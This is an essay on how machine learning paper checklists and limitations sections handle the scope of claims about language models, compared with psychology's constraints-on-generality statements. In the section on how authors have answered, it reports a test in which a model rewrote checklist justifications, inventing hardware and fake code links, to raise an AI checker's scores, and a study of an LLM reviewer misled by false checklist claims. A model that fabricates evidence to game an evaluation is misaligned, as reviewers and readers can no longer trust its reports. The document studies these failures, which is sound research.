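# What machine learning checklists and limitations sections require about the scope of empirical claims, compared with constraints-on-generality statements

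## What a statement of generality asks, and the forms it is compared with

Empirical papers in machine learning report results for particular models on particular tasks, but their conclusions usually extend to a model family, a training method or "language models" in general. A class-level claim is a conclusion about a whole class of models drawn from tests of a few. The scope of a claim is the set of models, tasks, settings and dates for which its authors assert that the finding holds. Since 2019, conferences, researchers and model developers have introduced several forms of disclosure that bear on scope, including checklists, limitations sections, impact statements and model cards. Psychologists, who have long drawn conclusions about people in general from tests of undergraduates, introduced a more specific form in 2017, the constraints-on-generality statement. In it, authors name the target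 population of a finding (all the cases the conclusion is about, not only those tested), justify that choice, and say where they do not expect the finding to hold.

Scope is easy to confuse with two other things that a good study should have. Suppose a team gives one chat model 500 multiple-choice questions, adds to each a remark that a professor favours a certain wrong answer, and finds that the model switches to that answer 30% of the time. A second team reruns the original code on the same questions and the same copy of the model and gets 30% again. That is reproducibility. If the second team instead writes 500 new questions of the same kind and again finds a rate near 30%, it has achieved a replication, because the data are new. Neither result tells anyone whether another developer's model would give way to the professor, or whether the first model would still do so if it reasoned at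 length before answering. Those are questions about the generalization of the finding: whether it holds for cases outside those tested. (Machine learning researchers also use "generalization" for a model's accuracy on held-out data, which is a different matter. A model can do very well on unseen questions while a finding about that model is true of no other.)

The forms differ in who writes them and for whom. The machine learning conference NeurIPS introduced its paper checklist in 2021; authors answer its questions when they submit, and reviewers consult the answers. Authors in natural language processing also write a Limitations section, which lists the weaknesses of their study for reviewers and later readers. The EMNLP conference made this section compulsory in 2022. Broader-impact statements, which describe the possible societal consequences of the research for the same readers, became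 a general requirement at NeurIPS in 2020. A model's developer writes a model card, a format Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, to describe the model's intended uses, evaluation results and limits for people who may use it or build on it. REFORMS, a checklist from 2023, is for researchers doing ML-based science, who use a machine learning model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim about the world, and for the referees who read their work. The constraints-on-generality statement is written for one more reader, the researcher who later tries to replicate the finding.

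### What goes into the statement

In *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017) proposed that every empirical paper use its discussion section to identify its target populations and explain why the sample represents them. They complained that few psychology papers did the first and even fewer did the second. A method section records where the participants came from, such as the psychology subject pool at the University of Illinois, but hardly any psychologist wants to draw a conclusion about that subject pool. The researcher has students in mind, or adults, or in some cases all mammals, and readers are left to assume the broadest group that seems plausible.

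They divided the task into four parts. For participants, authors say how far beyond the sample they expect the result to hold, and what another researcher would need to check to confirm that a new sample comes from the same population. For materials, they define the class of stimuli and the features any new stimulus must have. For procedure, they separate the steps a replication must follow closely from those it may change. For example, they say whether the effect needs isolated cubicles or would also appear in a shopping mall, and whether any undergraduate can run the session or only someone with training. The last part is the historical period. A study of attitudes to same-sex marriage from the 1990s might have different results in 2017, and the results of a study of party loyalty might depend on an election being a week away.

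Simons and colleagues required each of these claims to rest on either direct empirical evidence or a theoretical prediction that past research supports. They wanted readers to treat a theoretical claim of generality without compelling evidence as "not yet supported". In their scheme, a statement should list known boundaries, unless they are obvious (a study of auditory discrimination need not mention that participants must be able to hear). It should also list conditions tied to the substance of the study and "known unknowns", which are factors that an expert would suspect even though nobody has tested them. An experiment on grammatical gender, for instance, should mention languages that have none. The statement should leave out everything else and use a stock sentence to say that the authors "have no reason to believe" that anything else about the participants, the materials or the setting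 matters to the result.

One of their worked examples concerns bridge players, who predicted before each session how they would do against the other pairs. The players expected to do better than they did, yet remembered their past scores accurately. The sample statement extends this result to other games of skill in which people regularly face the same opponents, and cites similar findings in other groups, including unpublished evidence from chess players. It adds that a session of duplicate bridge involves some luck, so the combination of overoptimistic prediction and accurate memory may appear only in games that mix luck with skill. It also gives enough detail for a reader to run a direct replication, which needs bridge players ranging from near-novice to expert who meet at least weekly and cannot see one another's predictions.

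### Why a constraint differs from a limitation

"We tested only one model" is a limitation, and no later result can make it false. If the professor's remark has no effect on a second model, the authors can point to that sentence and keep their general conclusion; if the remark does work, they can count the result as support. They could instead state a constraint, such as "We expect this effect in any chat model trained on human ratings of its answers, but not in models before that training." If a chat model with that training then ignored the professor, the result would count against their claim, but they would expect it from a model without the training.

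So the statement works as a commitment made in advance. Simons and colleagues pointed out that authors who name all adults as their target population have accepted that a study of any sample of adults is a direct test of their claim. Psychologists distinguish a direct replication, which repeats the critical test on the same target population, from a conceptual one, which deliberately changes something to see whether the effect survives. When a replication fails, it is hard to tell which kind it was. Writing about ecology, Parker (2017) noted in *Is overstatement of generality an Open Science issue?* that conditions always differ somewhat between studies. The first team can always argue that one of these differences explains the discrepancy. The commentary *Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* (2018) attributes the difficulty to people's flexibility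 in interpreting procedural differences once they know the result, and a statement written beforehand removes that flexibility.

The two forms also differ in what readers can infer from an omission. If a limitations section does not mention a weakness, readers cannot tell whether the study lacks that weakness or the authors forgot it or were embarrassed to report it. In *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, a definition drafted for an open-science glossary, Elsherif writes that readers of a constraints-on-generality statement assume any condition the authors did not list has no theoretical relevance to whether the effect replicates. An author who leaves out the language of the prompts therefore implicitly claims that the language does not matter to replication.

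### From participants to models

Psychology's four parts carry over to studies of AI models with some stretching.

| Psychology | Studies of AI models | What the authors would commit to |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Model family, size, version and training stage | Which untested models should show the result, and on what grounds |
| Materials | Prompts and tasks | The class of prompts or tasks from which the tested ones come |
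| Procedure | Elicitation settings: standing instructions, reasoning mode, tools, sampling options | Which settings a replication must keep and which it may change |
| Historical period | Date of the tests, and the version on offer that day | Which later changes would put the result in doubt |

The first row is the most difficult. When a psychologist writes "adults", everyone can recognise the members of that set. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asked what a representative sample of language models would be and found no clear principles for answering. He defined a single model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, each of which can affect how the model behaves. He noted that one could add further dimensions, such as the prompt, which would make the population even harder to define.

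In the meantime, an author can do what he did in his own experiment, which was to choose a small population and keep to it. He used the Pythia models, an openly released series, in four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size came in nine versions that differed only in the random seed, the arbitrary starting point of training. In each model he looked for attention heads (components that determine which earlier words the model draws on) that attend to the immediately preceding token, a word or word fragment. These heads appeared at about the same time in all the models, after roughly 1,000 training steps or two billion tokens, though somewhat earlier in larger models. Their position in the network varied a good deal more, especially between sizes. A constraints-on-generality statement for this study could claim generality across seeds for the timing, would have to add a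 correction for size, and should claim much less for the position. An author therefore has to specify which parts of a finding generalize, as well as how far. Because the Pythia models were all trained on the same text, this experiment cannot show whether any of the results hold for models trained on other data.

For the other rows, the evidence mostly supports caution about generalizing. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a framework for psychological research with language models, reports that findings carry over surprisingly poorly from one prompt wording to another. It adds that a result in GPT-4 does not automatically extend to LLaMA or Claude, since differences in architecture and training can produce systems that seem similar but work differently. Studies that use models to simulate people also need to name the human population being simulated. Here too, the breadth of a claim depends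 on the task, since simulated agents may generalize better where behaviour follows shared social scripts than where the task needs people to differ from one another independently.

Researchers who report elicitation settings and dates may not know exactly what procedure they ran, a problem psychologists rarely face. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, examined closed models, whose providers hide the steps between input and output text. Those steps can include a system prompt placed before the user's words, a filter on the output, a web search or an undisclosed method of choosing each next word. Researchers who test such a product cannot tell whether the language model or another part of the product produced the behaviour. The product may also change over time. On one test of recognising prime numbers, the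 scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Both of those GPT-3.5 versions have since been withdrawn, so nobody can replicate a finding about them.

Michaelov and colleagues concluded that findings on closed models apply reliably only to the particular runs of the particular instances tested. They advised authors to report the approximate version and the date, so that readers at least know when they should definitely not assume the same behaviour, and they told reviewers to treat badly scoped conclusions as grounds for rejection. The psychologists' proposal is more permissive, since it lets authors extend a claim past the sample when they can give a reason. The two are compatible if authors present a claim about the next version as an untested expectation. The version of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download, stays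 fixed, though hardware and software can still alter the output.

Some claims hardly need a target population. If a paper asserts only that a system exists that can do a certain task or will produce a certain harmful output, one documented case is enough. Michaelov and colleagues regarded closed models as perfectly suitable for such existence proofs. A paper needs a statement of generality once it claims that models in general behave as the documented one did.

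### Objections

Simons and colleagues conceded the objection that authors cannot know the boundaries of their own finding, since nobody can foresee every factor that might change an effect. Their list therefore covers only known and suspected factors, and the stock sentence marks the limit of what the authors know. A wrong guess is also useful, because a later failure to replicate within the stated population corrects a claim the authors actually made.

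This reply is weaker for AI models than for people. When psychologists write that they have no reason to suspect that other features of the setting affect their results, they draw on long experience of which features of a laboratory matter. With language models, many studies have found that small changes in a prompt can shift the results, and with a closed model the authors do not know the whole prompt. The stock sentence would often be false if copied unchanged into a paper on language models. An honest version would name the settings that the authors varied without effect and call the rest untested.

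Required statements also tend to become boilerplate, and this proposal includes some stock wording of its own. Its response is that the link between a sample and a population differs from study to study, so the content of the statements must differ too. The best evidence it offers is an example statement for a false-memory experiment, in which students came to "remember" a childhood prank that never happened. One of the researchers had interviewed every subject, and the statement says she was thought to be unusually good at presenting the suggestions and motivating the students, which may have raised the rate of false memories. No template would produce that remark. The example shows that a specific statement is possible, but it comes from people describing their own work to promote the idea, so it doesn't show what thousands of authors would write the night before a conference deadline.

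Medical research offers a test of whether a limitations section already does the job of a constraints-on-generality statement. The systematic review *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research* found that 335 articles, or 62.9% of those examined, mentioned limits on generalizability. In 175 of the 335 (52.2%), the authors still generalized beyond their study population. The review's totals imply a figure of about 56% for articles that mentioned no such limits. The review found no evidence of an association between mentioning the limits and keeping within them. Of the 285 articles that generalized, only 78 reported anything about the study that might support doing so. The comparison is observational and does not measure constraints-on-generality statements, but it does suggest that authors do not justify the breadth of their claims unprompted, and that justification is what a limitations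 section usually lacks.

Some advocates go further and would drop the limitations section. *Psychedelic Research and the Need for Transparency* presents the statement as a structured replacement for it. But papers still need a separate place to report faults of measurement, design and statistics. If the answer key in the professor experiment had errors, for example, so that some of the "wrong" answers were right, the study would have mismeasured its effect in the one model it tested, and no description of the target population would reveal this.

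### Yarkoni's argument: the statistics must match the claim

A deeper objection is that authors should describe their scope, but that describing it is not enough. In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni argued that psychological hypotheses are verbal while the tests of them are statistical, and that a test supports a hypothesis only if both refer to roughly the same set of possible observations. Usually the verbal hypothesis covers far more observations than the test does.

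He began with the Stroop task, in which people take longer to name the ink colour of a word when the word spells a different colour. A naive analysis treats every trial as interchangeable. A better one lets people differ:

*y = β₀ + β₁X + u₀ + u₁X + e*

Here *y* is the response time, *X* marks whether word and ink conflict, and *β₁* is the average Stroop effect. The random effects *u₀* and *u₁* allow baseline speed and the size of the effect to vary from person to person, and they treat the people tested as a sample from a larger population. Including them usually widens the margin of error around *β₁*, but the researcher may then apply the estimate to new people from that population.

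The same reasoning applies to stimuli, instructions, laboratories and experimenters, which researchers also mean to generalize over. The usual model has no terms for these, which amounts to assuming that their effect is exactly zero. Yarkoni cited work which found that ignoring stimulus variation inflated test statistics by as much as 300% and could easily push the false positive rate above 60% under realistic assumptions.

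Yarkoni's main case is verbal overshadowing, the idea that describing a face in words makes a person worse at recognising it later. A large replication project ran the classic experiment at 31 sites with more than 2,000 participants and reported a robust effect. However, every site showed the same video of the same perpetrator, followed by the same line-up. Yarkoni refitted the data with a term for variation between videos. He could not estimate that variance from a single video, so he tried several assumed values. At zero, the conventional assumption, the effect held. At 0.05, which is less than the variance of 0.075 he estimated between sites, the 95% interval included negative values. At 0.5, about the size of the residual variance within sites, the interval ran from −0.8 to 0.91, almost the whole range the measure allows, so the large sample gave a precise estimate for one video but little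 information about verbal overshadowing in general.

In AI research, testing ten thousand prompts on one model closely resembles showing one video to two thousand people. Adding prompts shrinks the error bar, but the error bar does not measure between-model variation, which is how much the effect differs from one model to another.

Yarkoni still strongly endorsed the statement. He acknowledged that better statistical models alone will not be enough for most studies, because the factors that researchers want to generalize over never varied in their data. Authors can then support the generalization only with argument and outside evidence. Parker had suggested an arrangement that fits both positions. Authors would write two linked passages, the first giving the scope of inference that their sampling design supports and the second giving the wider generality they expect, with the other studies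 or known mechanisms that justify it. A paper on one model would claim statistical support for that model only, and would argue separately for any wider generality.

Part of the objection still holds, because a statement of generality shows how broad a claim is but cannot make a narrow claim important. Yarkoni held that if an effect varies widely from one context to the next, it matters little whether any single version of it replicates. Authors could write a carefully narrow statement, see the finding replicate within it every time, and still have established something that nobody needed to know.

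### Uptake in psychology and ecology

There is little evidence of uptake, and most of it concerns what editors and advisers ask for rather than what authors do. The clearest case is *Psychological Science*, a leading general psychology journal. Its *2019 Submission Guidelines* (2019) told authors to be frank about limits on precision and generality, and referred them to the 2017 proposal. Its *Manuscript Structure, Style, and Content Guidelines* (2024) use the phrase itself, saying that a discussion section should consider the study's limitations, including "constraints on the generality of the findings", and how they affect the conclusions.

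The rules that Psychological Science (2026) issued in June are more forceful. Authors must explicitly discuss the limits on generalizability, include the most important limitations in their conclusions and abstract, and explain their choice of sample in the method section. The journal lists overclaiming among the common reasons for rejecting a paper without review. Yet the editors have adopted the idea but not the template. They treat generality as a limitation, and the passages on the discussion section do not require a justified target population or the closing sentence that establishes what omissions mean, so an author could comply with a well-phrased list of weaknesses.

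*Disrupting Racism and Global Exclusion in Academic Publishing*, by Ledgerwood, Lawson and colleagues, describes a Society for Personality and Social Psychology task force that produced resources for writing about constraints on generalizability. In a 2025 leaflet, the National Academies advise journal editors to require constraints on generality in all manuscripts, so that readers can place research in its context. In ecology, Parker had for years asked his undergraduates to work out the scope of inference of published papers, which they found hard, partly because the papers so rarely stated it. He learned of the constraints-on-generality statement in 2017, after two colleagues heard about it at a psychology conference. He doubted that scientists who gain by generalizing would adopt it out of goodwill, and thought that journals might have to require it, though many journals also gain from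 overgeneralization. His essay argues for adopting the statement and names no ecology journal that had done so.

Recommendations to write a constraints-on-generality statement are easier to find than data on how often authors write one and how specific those statements are. The nearest work in psychology, *What Limitations Are Reported in Short Articles in Social and Personality Psychology?* (Clarke, Schiavone and Vazire, 2023), sorts the limitations reported in one journal between 2010 and 2020 by the type of validity each one concerned. Such a tally can track how much attention researchers in a field give to generalizability, but it would count "our participants were all students" and a fully argued target population as one mention each.

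## Answering the NeurIPS checklist on claims and limitations

Everyone who submits to NeurIPS must complete a paper checklist, and its first two items concern the scope of the paper's claims. An author can answer both carefully, by comparing the abstract with the results and admitting some weaknesses, without saying which models the finding is about, because neither item requires it.

### What the two items ask for

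In the NeurIPS template for 2026 submissions, each checklist item has a question, guidelines, and space for an answer and a short justification. In item 1, "Claims", authors answer whether the claims in the abstract and introduction "accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope". Under the guidelines, authors should state these claims clearly, along with any important assumptions and limitations. The claims should match what the authors found and convey how far the results "can be expected to generalize to other settings". Authors may mention a larger goal as motivation if they make clear that the paper does not reach it.

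The guideline on generalization is the part of the two items closest to a statement of generality. It applies to the wording of the claim itself, so an author cannot satisfy it with a disclaimer later in the paper. In the professor experiment, a single chat model deferred 30% of the time. Writing "language models defer to authority" in the abstract would break the guideline unless the authors had grounds to expect the same of other models. However, NeurIPS does not define "other settings", so one author may take it to mean new questions and another new models, and both can answer yes.

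The question in item 2 is "Does the paper discuss the limitations of the work performed by the authors?" NeurIPS encourages authors to give limitations a section of their own. They should state their strong assumptions, say how well the results hold up if those assumptions fail, and consider how they might fail in practice. They should reflect on the scope of their claims, for example if they tested their approach on only a few datasets or with only a few runs. They should also discuss what affects performance. For example, a facial recognition system may do badly on low-resolution images, and a speech-to-text system may fail on the technical terms in a lecture. The remaining guidelines concern computational efficiency, privacy, fairness and the value of honesty.

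These examples suit a paper that proposes a method and tests it on several datasets, since such a paper may have too few datasets or runs. A study of how existing language models behave can use thousands of prompts but only two or three models. The guidelines do not mention that case, so although authors can extend "a few datasets" to "a few models", they have to think of doing so themselves.

### What a complete answer can omit

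An author can complete both items without naming a target population, defending it or saying where the result should not hold. The author can judge that the claims match the results while leaving a phrase such as "language models" undefined. Under item 2, the author can then add that the study covered only three models. This is a limitation but not a constraint on generality, because it doesn't say which other models the result should apply to.

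NeurIPS does not ask authors why they chose those three models either. A team that picked them because it already had accounts with the provider can give the same answers as a team that picked them to cover different developers and training methods. Under the nearest rule, in the Code of Ethics that NeurIPS (2026) includes in its handbook, authors who collect or choose datasets should communicate how far these are "representative of their intended population" and support any claim of universal representation with concrete evidence. If the rule covered models as well as datasets, it would require much of what goes into a constraints-on-generality statement. The checklist covers the rule only indirectly, through a later item on whether the research conforms to the code as a whole.

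The facial recognition example names conditions in which a system does badly, which is close to stating where a result should fail. But "Our method does worse on blurred images" describes performance that someone has already observed, whereas a constraint on generality predicts a result that perhaps nobody has obtained yet. An author could put such a prediction in the limitations section, but no guideline requires it.

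### Choosing between yes, no and n/a

NeurIPS desk-rejects any paper submitted without the checklist, before reviewers see it. Authors must answer each question yes, no or n/a and justify the answer in one or two sentences, even if it is n/a. If they answer yes, they should point to the section that supports it. A no is acceptable with a proper reason, such as that error bars would have taken too much computing, and in general neither a no nor an n/a is grounds for rejection. Reviewers and area chairs see the answers, and NeurIPS publishes them with the final paper. The checklist template requires the justification, but NeurIPS calls it optional on its separate guidelines page, so authors who write one comply with both.

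The Claims item is an exception to this leniency. The template warns that a no or an n/a there "will not be perceived well by the reviewers". An n/a means that the abstract and introduction leave out the paper's claims, and a no means that they misrepresent its contributions or scope. Hardly any author would submit either answer, because rewriting an abstract takes less effort than defending a bad one. So if the item has any effect, it is before submission, when an author rereads the abstract and narrows a claim. Almost everyone then answers yes, and the answer gives reviewers little information.

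In the checklist's general instructions, n/a means that a question does not apply or that the information is not available. For item 2, Limitations, it means that the paper has no limitations, while no means that the paper has some but does not discuss them. An author who enters n/a because the question seems irrelevant to a short theoretical paper has therefore declared that the paper has no limitations. An author can hardly justify that answer for an empirical paper. Answering no can be honest, but adding a paragraph on the limitations would allow the author to answer yes.

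Most authors will answer yes to both items, so papers will differ mainly in their justifications. For the professor experiment, an author could write under Claims, "Yes. The abstract and introduction accurately state our contributions," but this only restates the question. A more useful answer would be, "Yes. The abstract limits the 30% figure to the one model we tested. Section 5 explains why we expect the effect in other chat models and says we haven't tested this." A reviewer can check both of those sentences against the paper. Under Limitations, "Yes, see Section 6" would be more useful if it added that the section discusses testing only one model, with English prompts and without extended reasoning.

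### The wording since 2021

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) designed the checklist to encourage disclosure more than to enforce a standard. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, they explained that they had framed most of the questions in terms of transparency. They hoped authors would address the weaknesses of their work, but asked them at least to document them. They put the checklist in the paper template so that authors would notice the questions early, and they tried to keep the burden small. As early as 2021, they wrote that answering no was "not a grounds for rejection".

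The Claims question in the *Checklist* section of the 2021 template has the same wording that NeurIPS uses now. The Limitations question was then "Did you describe the limitations of your work?" The current version is about what the paper contains rather than what the author did, so a reader can check the answer against the paper. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reprints the 2024 checklist, in which both questions and their guidelines already had their 2026 wording.

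The rules for answering the checklist have changed more than its questions. In 2021, authors could omit justifications for their answers, and Beygelzimer and colleagues only encouraged them to include the checklist in the published paper. The current template calls for both, so readers as well as reviewers can see how authors justified answering yes.

### Two abstracts from 2026

A recent paper shows how much the Claims guideline leaves open to interpretation. In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026) removed one to three sentences from stories, news articles and encyclopedia entries and had 20 open models fill the gap. A model with 2 billion parameters received the highest quality score, 4.02 out of 5, while one with 70 billion received 3.71. The abstract gives the number of models and their range of sizes and identifies them as open,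 but it draws a conclusion about what makes the task difficult for "current LLMs".

The phrase "current LLMs" in the abstract includes closed models, and the team tested none. It also includes any model that was current in September 2026, but the papers the team cites for its six model families date from 2023 to 2025. Hossain and colleagues say they used open models because other researchers can obtain them and reproduce the comparison. This is a good reason to test open models, but it is not evidence that other models behave the same way. The team could still answer yes to item 1 in good faith, since it disclosed its sample. A reviewer who read the guideline strictly could ask the team to replace "current LLMs" with "the open models we tested".

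In *ORCA*, Hemmat, Sanian and colleagues (2026) keep their claims closer to their results. They propose a training method that helps image generators give the right property to the right object, so that a prompt for a red fox does not produce a green one. Their abstract names the three networks in which they measured an improvement. They also prove a theorem about how much visual information the method can recover. In the paragraph that follows, headed "Scope of the analysis", they say that the theorem "says nothing about optimisation" and that only their experiments support the claim about matching properties to objects. A justification under item 1 could refer to that paragraph.

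Even so, the abstract contains no prediction about networks other than the three that Hemmat and colleagues name, which have between 130 million and 458 million parameters. A reader has to guess whether the method would help a much larger generator. The paper's wording fits item 1 well, but a constraints-on-generality statement would still add a prediction of this kind.

### How authors have answered

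In 2024, authors could ask GPT-4 to check their checklist answers before submitting to NeurIPS. For each question, Goldberg and colleagues gave the model the paper, the guidelines, and the author's answer and justification, and it returned comments and a score. They received 234 submissions covering 184 papers. Authors answered yes to most questions. Many chose n/a for questions on theory or human subjects, and a notable number answered no on code and data and on error bars.

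GPT-4 marked between 8 and 13 of the 15 answers in every submission as needing improvement. These counts don't measure how many answers were false, because the tool gave the same label to answers with critical faults and answers that merely needed work, and because it made mistakes. Of the 52 authors who described problems in a survey, 20 called it inaccurate and 14 too strict. One author reported that it had mistaken a thought experiment for a real one and asked for details of the set-up. When authors resubmitted a paper without changing an answer or its justification, the verdict on that answer still changed 19% of the time, although some of them may have edited the paper in between.

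Most of the comments on the two scope items were about something other than scope. On Claims, the most common theme was advice to clarify and emphasise what was new, which 122 submissions received. Comments on real-world use and generalizability went to 31. On Limitations, 212 submissions received general advice about openness and future work, 67 received comments on computing cost, and 38 on datasets. GPT-4 also sorted the comments into themes, so these counts are rough. But it had the same guidelines as the authors, and none of the themes that Goldberg and colleagues list for either item is about which models a study tested.

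Authors responded mainly by writing longer justifications in the checklist. In the 40 cases where they submitted the same paper twice, they changed at least one justification in 39 and at least one answer in 22, usually only one answer. More than half of the revised justifications at least doubled in length. In the survey, 14 authors planned to improve their justifications, while at most two mentioned changing the abstract or introduction, and at most two mentioned the discussion of limitations. The comparison of resubmissions covered only the checklists, so it would have missed improvements to the papers themselves, such as a narrower abstract.

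Goldberg and colleagues also tested whether authors could manipulate the tool's scores. They had a second model rewrite the justifications without changing the papers, and after three rounds the scores had risen on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new justifications described hardware that wasn't in the paper or gave a made-up link to code, and the tool accepted them.

All of this comes from volunteers who had read a blog post about the tool. *Use of an LLM as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, a later summary by Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, reports that 17,491 papers were submitted to the conference, so about 1% of them were included. Authors who ask for extra comments on a checklist are probably more conscientious than the rest. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so its error rate is a poor guide to that of a checker built today.

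Language models can still be misled by false justifications, though. In a bachelor's thesis, *Analysis of Results in the ML Research Field*, Opritoiu (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash papers whose checklists contradicted the text. In 8 of 10 cases where the checklist contained a false link to code, the model took its evidence from the checklist. Warning the model not to trust the authors' answers made it more critical, but only removing the checklist stopped it from consulting them. The test was small and concerned reproducibility, but a reviewer who uses a model to check the scope of a paper's claims could reasonably remove the checklist first.

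A companion thesis shows how little a bare answer on Claims distinguishes between papers. Simeonova (2026), in *Large Language Models for Reviewing Research Papers*, removed the authors' checklists from 80 accepted NeurIPS 2024 papers, and had both people and Gemini 3 Flash fill them in afresh. On Claims the two agreed 99% of the time. Yet Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was zero:

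*κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)*

Here *Pₒ* is the observed agreement and *Pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose people answered yes for 79 of 80 papers and the model answered yes for all 80. They would agree on 79 papers, but answering yes every time without reading the papers would produce the same agreement, so *Pₒ* equals *Pₑ* and kappa is zero. On the Limitations question, agreement was 92% but kappa was 0.21, only slightly better than chance.

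Simeonova attributes the result on Claims to the sample, since papers that passed review should have accurate abstracts. A yes-or-no question may also be too coarse to identify an abstract that slightly overstates the paper's results. Her data cannot separate the two explanations. Her own research team supplied the human answers, and few papers had more than one rater.

The closest large audit of authors' own answers since 2024 covers a related checklist. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to natural language processing conferences, based its checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS version. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) examined the checklists published with papers at EMNLP 2025. It judged justifications for "no" answers by word count, but notes that a ten-word justification may be perfectly adequate even though the software would mark it as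 inadequate. It left justifications for "yes" answers to future work, and those are the ones that matter for questions about claims and limitations, because so few authors answer anything else.

Published checklists sometimes show signs of haste. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) still includes the instruction block that NeurIPS tells authors to delete. This suggests that nobody proofread that page closely, but the slip is harmless and doesn't prove anything about the answers below it.

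A broader objection is that the checklist relies on self-reporting. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) argues that someone who fabricated results can answer yes to everything, so the checklist "verifies intention, not execution". There is also some doubt about its effect on honest authors. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found no systematic improvement in how experiments were documented after five AI conferences adopted reproducibility checklists. Scope is easier to verify than the honesty of an experiment, since a reviewer can compare the abstract with the list of models without rerunning anything. But if the authors have not said which models they mean by "language models", the reviewer has to decide what the claim covers before judging whether it is too broad.

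## What reproducibility items cover, and why error bars do not show generality

Most checklist questions about experiments are meant to help others repeat the experiments. In the NeurIPS checklist, these are items 4 to 8, on reproducibility, code and data, settings, error bars and computing resources. An author who tested a single model can answer all five fully and honestly. The item on error bars needs the most care because readers can easily mistake a narrow interval for evidence that a finding is general.

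### NeurIPS items 4 to 8

Under item 4 of its checklist, NeurIPS asks authors to disclose whatever another team would need to reproduce the main results, to the extent that it affects the paper's claims. Authors don't have to release code, but they must provide a reasonable way to reproduce the results, such as detailed instructions, a saved copy of a trained model or access to a hosted one. Reviewers will count a "no" answer against a paper that includes experiments. For closed models, NeurIPS accepts restricted access as long as other researchers have some way to reproduce or verify the results, though they lose that access if the provider withdraws the model.

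Item 5 covers public code and data. NeurIPS will not reject a paper merely for answering no, unless the code is central to the contribution, as it is for a new benchmark. Authors who release code should give the exact command and software environment, and say which experiments their scripts omit. Items 4 and 5 both concern rerunning a result. Public code also makes it easier to test how far a result generalizes, since a second team can run the same script on another model, but a yes to item 5 does not show what that team would find.

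Item 6 asks for the training and test details needed to understand the results, such as the data splits and the choice of hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, like the learning rate). In a study of finished chat models, the equivalent details are the elicitation settings. Item 6 also concerns rerunning the study and, unlike a constraints-on-generality statement, does not ask which of these settings a replication must keep.

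Item 8, on computing resources, is also mainly for people who plan to rerun the work. Authors report the hardware, memory and time for each run and estimate the total. NeurIPS adds that they should disclose whether the whole project used more computing than the reported experiments, for example on failed attempts. This disclosure bears slightly on how widely a result holds. If a team tried a technique on seven models and wrote up the four where it worked, unexplained extra computing might lead a reviewer to ask about the other three. But the guideline covers only the amount of computing, not what the unreported runs found.

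Under the remaining item, item 7, authors should report error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for the experiments that support the main claims. They should explain how they calculated the bars and what they assumed. They should also state whether each bar is a standard deviation (the spread of individual results) or a standard error (the uncertainty of an average), and which "factors of variability" it captures. NeurIPS gives four examples of these factors: the split between training and test data, the initialization, the random drawing of some parameter, and the overall run under given conditions.

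These examples suit papers that propose a training method. If a team trains the same network from ten random starting points, its error bar supports a modest generalization to further runs of the same training procedure. A team that studies already trained chat models usually varies only the questions, so its error bar applies to more questions of that kind put to the same model. The choice of model is also a factor of variability, and an author can name it even though it isn't among the examples. A useful justification under item 7 would be, "Yes. The bars are 95% intervals over questions within each model and do not include differences between models."

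### What other venues ask

AAAI, which runs one of the large general AI conferences, has authors complete a *Reproducibility Checklist*. In two of the opening items, they report whether the paper includes an outline or pseudocode of any new method and the background references that a less familiar reader would need to replicate the work. In another, they report whether the paper clearly separates opinion, hypothesis and speculation from facts and results. They must answer this one yes or no, although they can answer "partial" for the outline. This item bears on generality because when authors have tested four models, their expectation that a fifth will behave the same way is a hypothesis, and they should answer no if the paper presents it as a result.

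The Responsible NLP checklist from ACL Rolling Review has more detailed questions about experiments, and the answers all help others rerun them. Authors give the number of parameters in their models and the computing budget for all experiments, including those that did not lead to the published results. They describe their hyperparameter search, even if they stopped it early. They state whether a score comes from a single run, the best of several or an average, and they name the versions of software packages, because two implementations of the same metric can give slightly different scores.

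Two of the checklist's questions about data concern scope. Under B5, authors document the domains, languages, linguistic phenomena and demographic groups that their data cover, so a reader can at least see that every prompt was in English. The guidance for D5, which is about the people behind the data, calls for a statement describing who wrote the texts and "the population that it is intended to represent." This is a target population in the psychologists' sense, but it consists of writers. Authors also report the size of the models they test, but the checklist has no question about which other models these are meant to represent.

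ICML based its 2024 paper guidelines on the 2022 NeurIPS checklist. For 2026, IJCAI offers authors and reviewers a checklist for judging how reproducible a paper is, but does not expect authors to submit the checklist. Its rating scheme does not require public code or data if the description would let an expert confidently reproduce the main results once given the missing resources. The 2026 NeurIPS call for reproducibility papers lists the reproduction and replication of published claims as one topic and their generalizability as another, so the organisers evidently think a separate study may be needed to establish how far a claim generalizes.

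### How authors have answered

In 2019 NeurIPS required authors to complete an earlier form, the Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist, at submission and again with the final paper. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports the results. It lists conclusions that go beyond the evidence among the reasons why findings in the field fail to hold up, but the programme it describes dealt primarily with reproducibility.

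Of the papers submitted, 97% claimed to describe their method clearly, and 87% claimed to define their reported measures clearly. Yet 36% answered that error bars were not applicable, although only 9% gave theory as their main subject. Many authors with experiments apparently thought it was enough to report a result without error bars.

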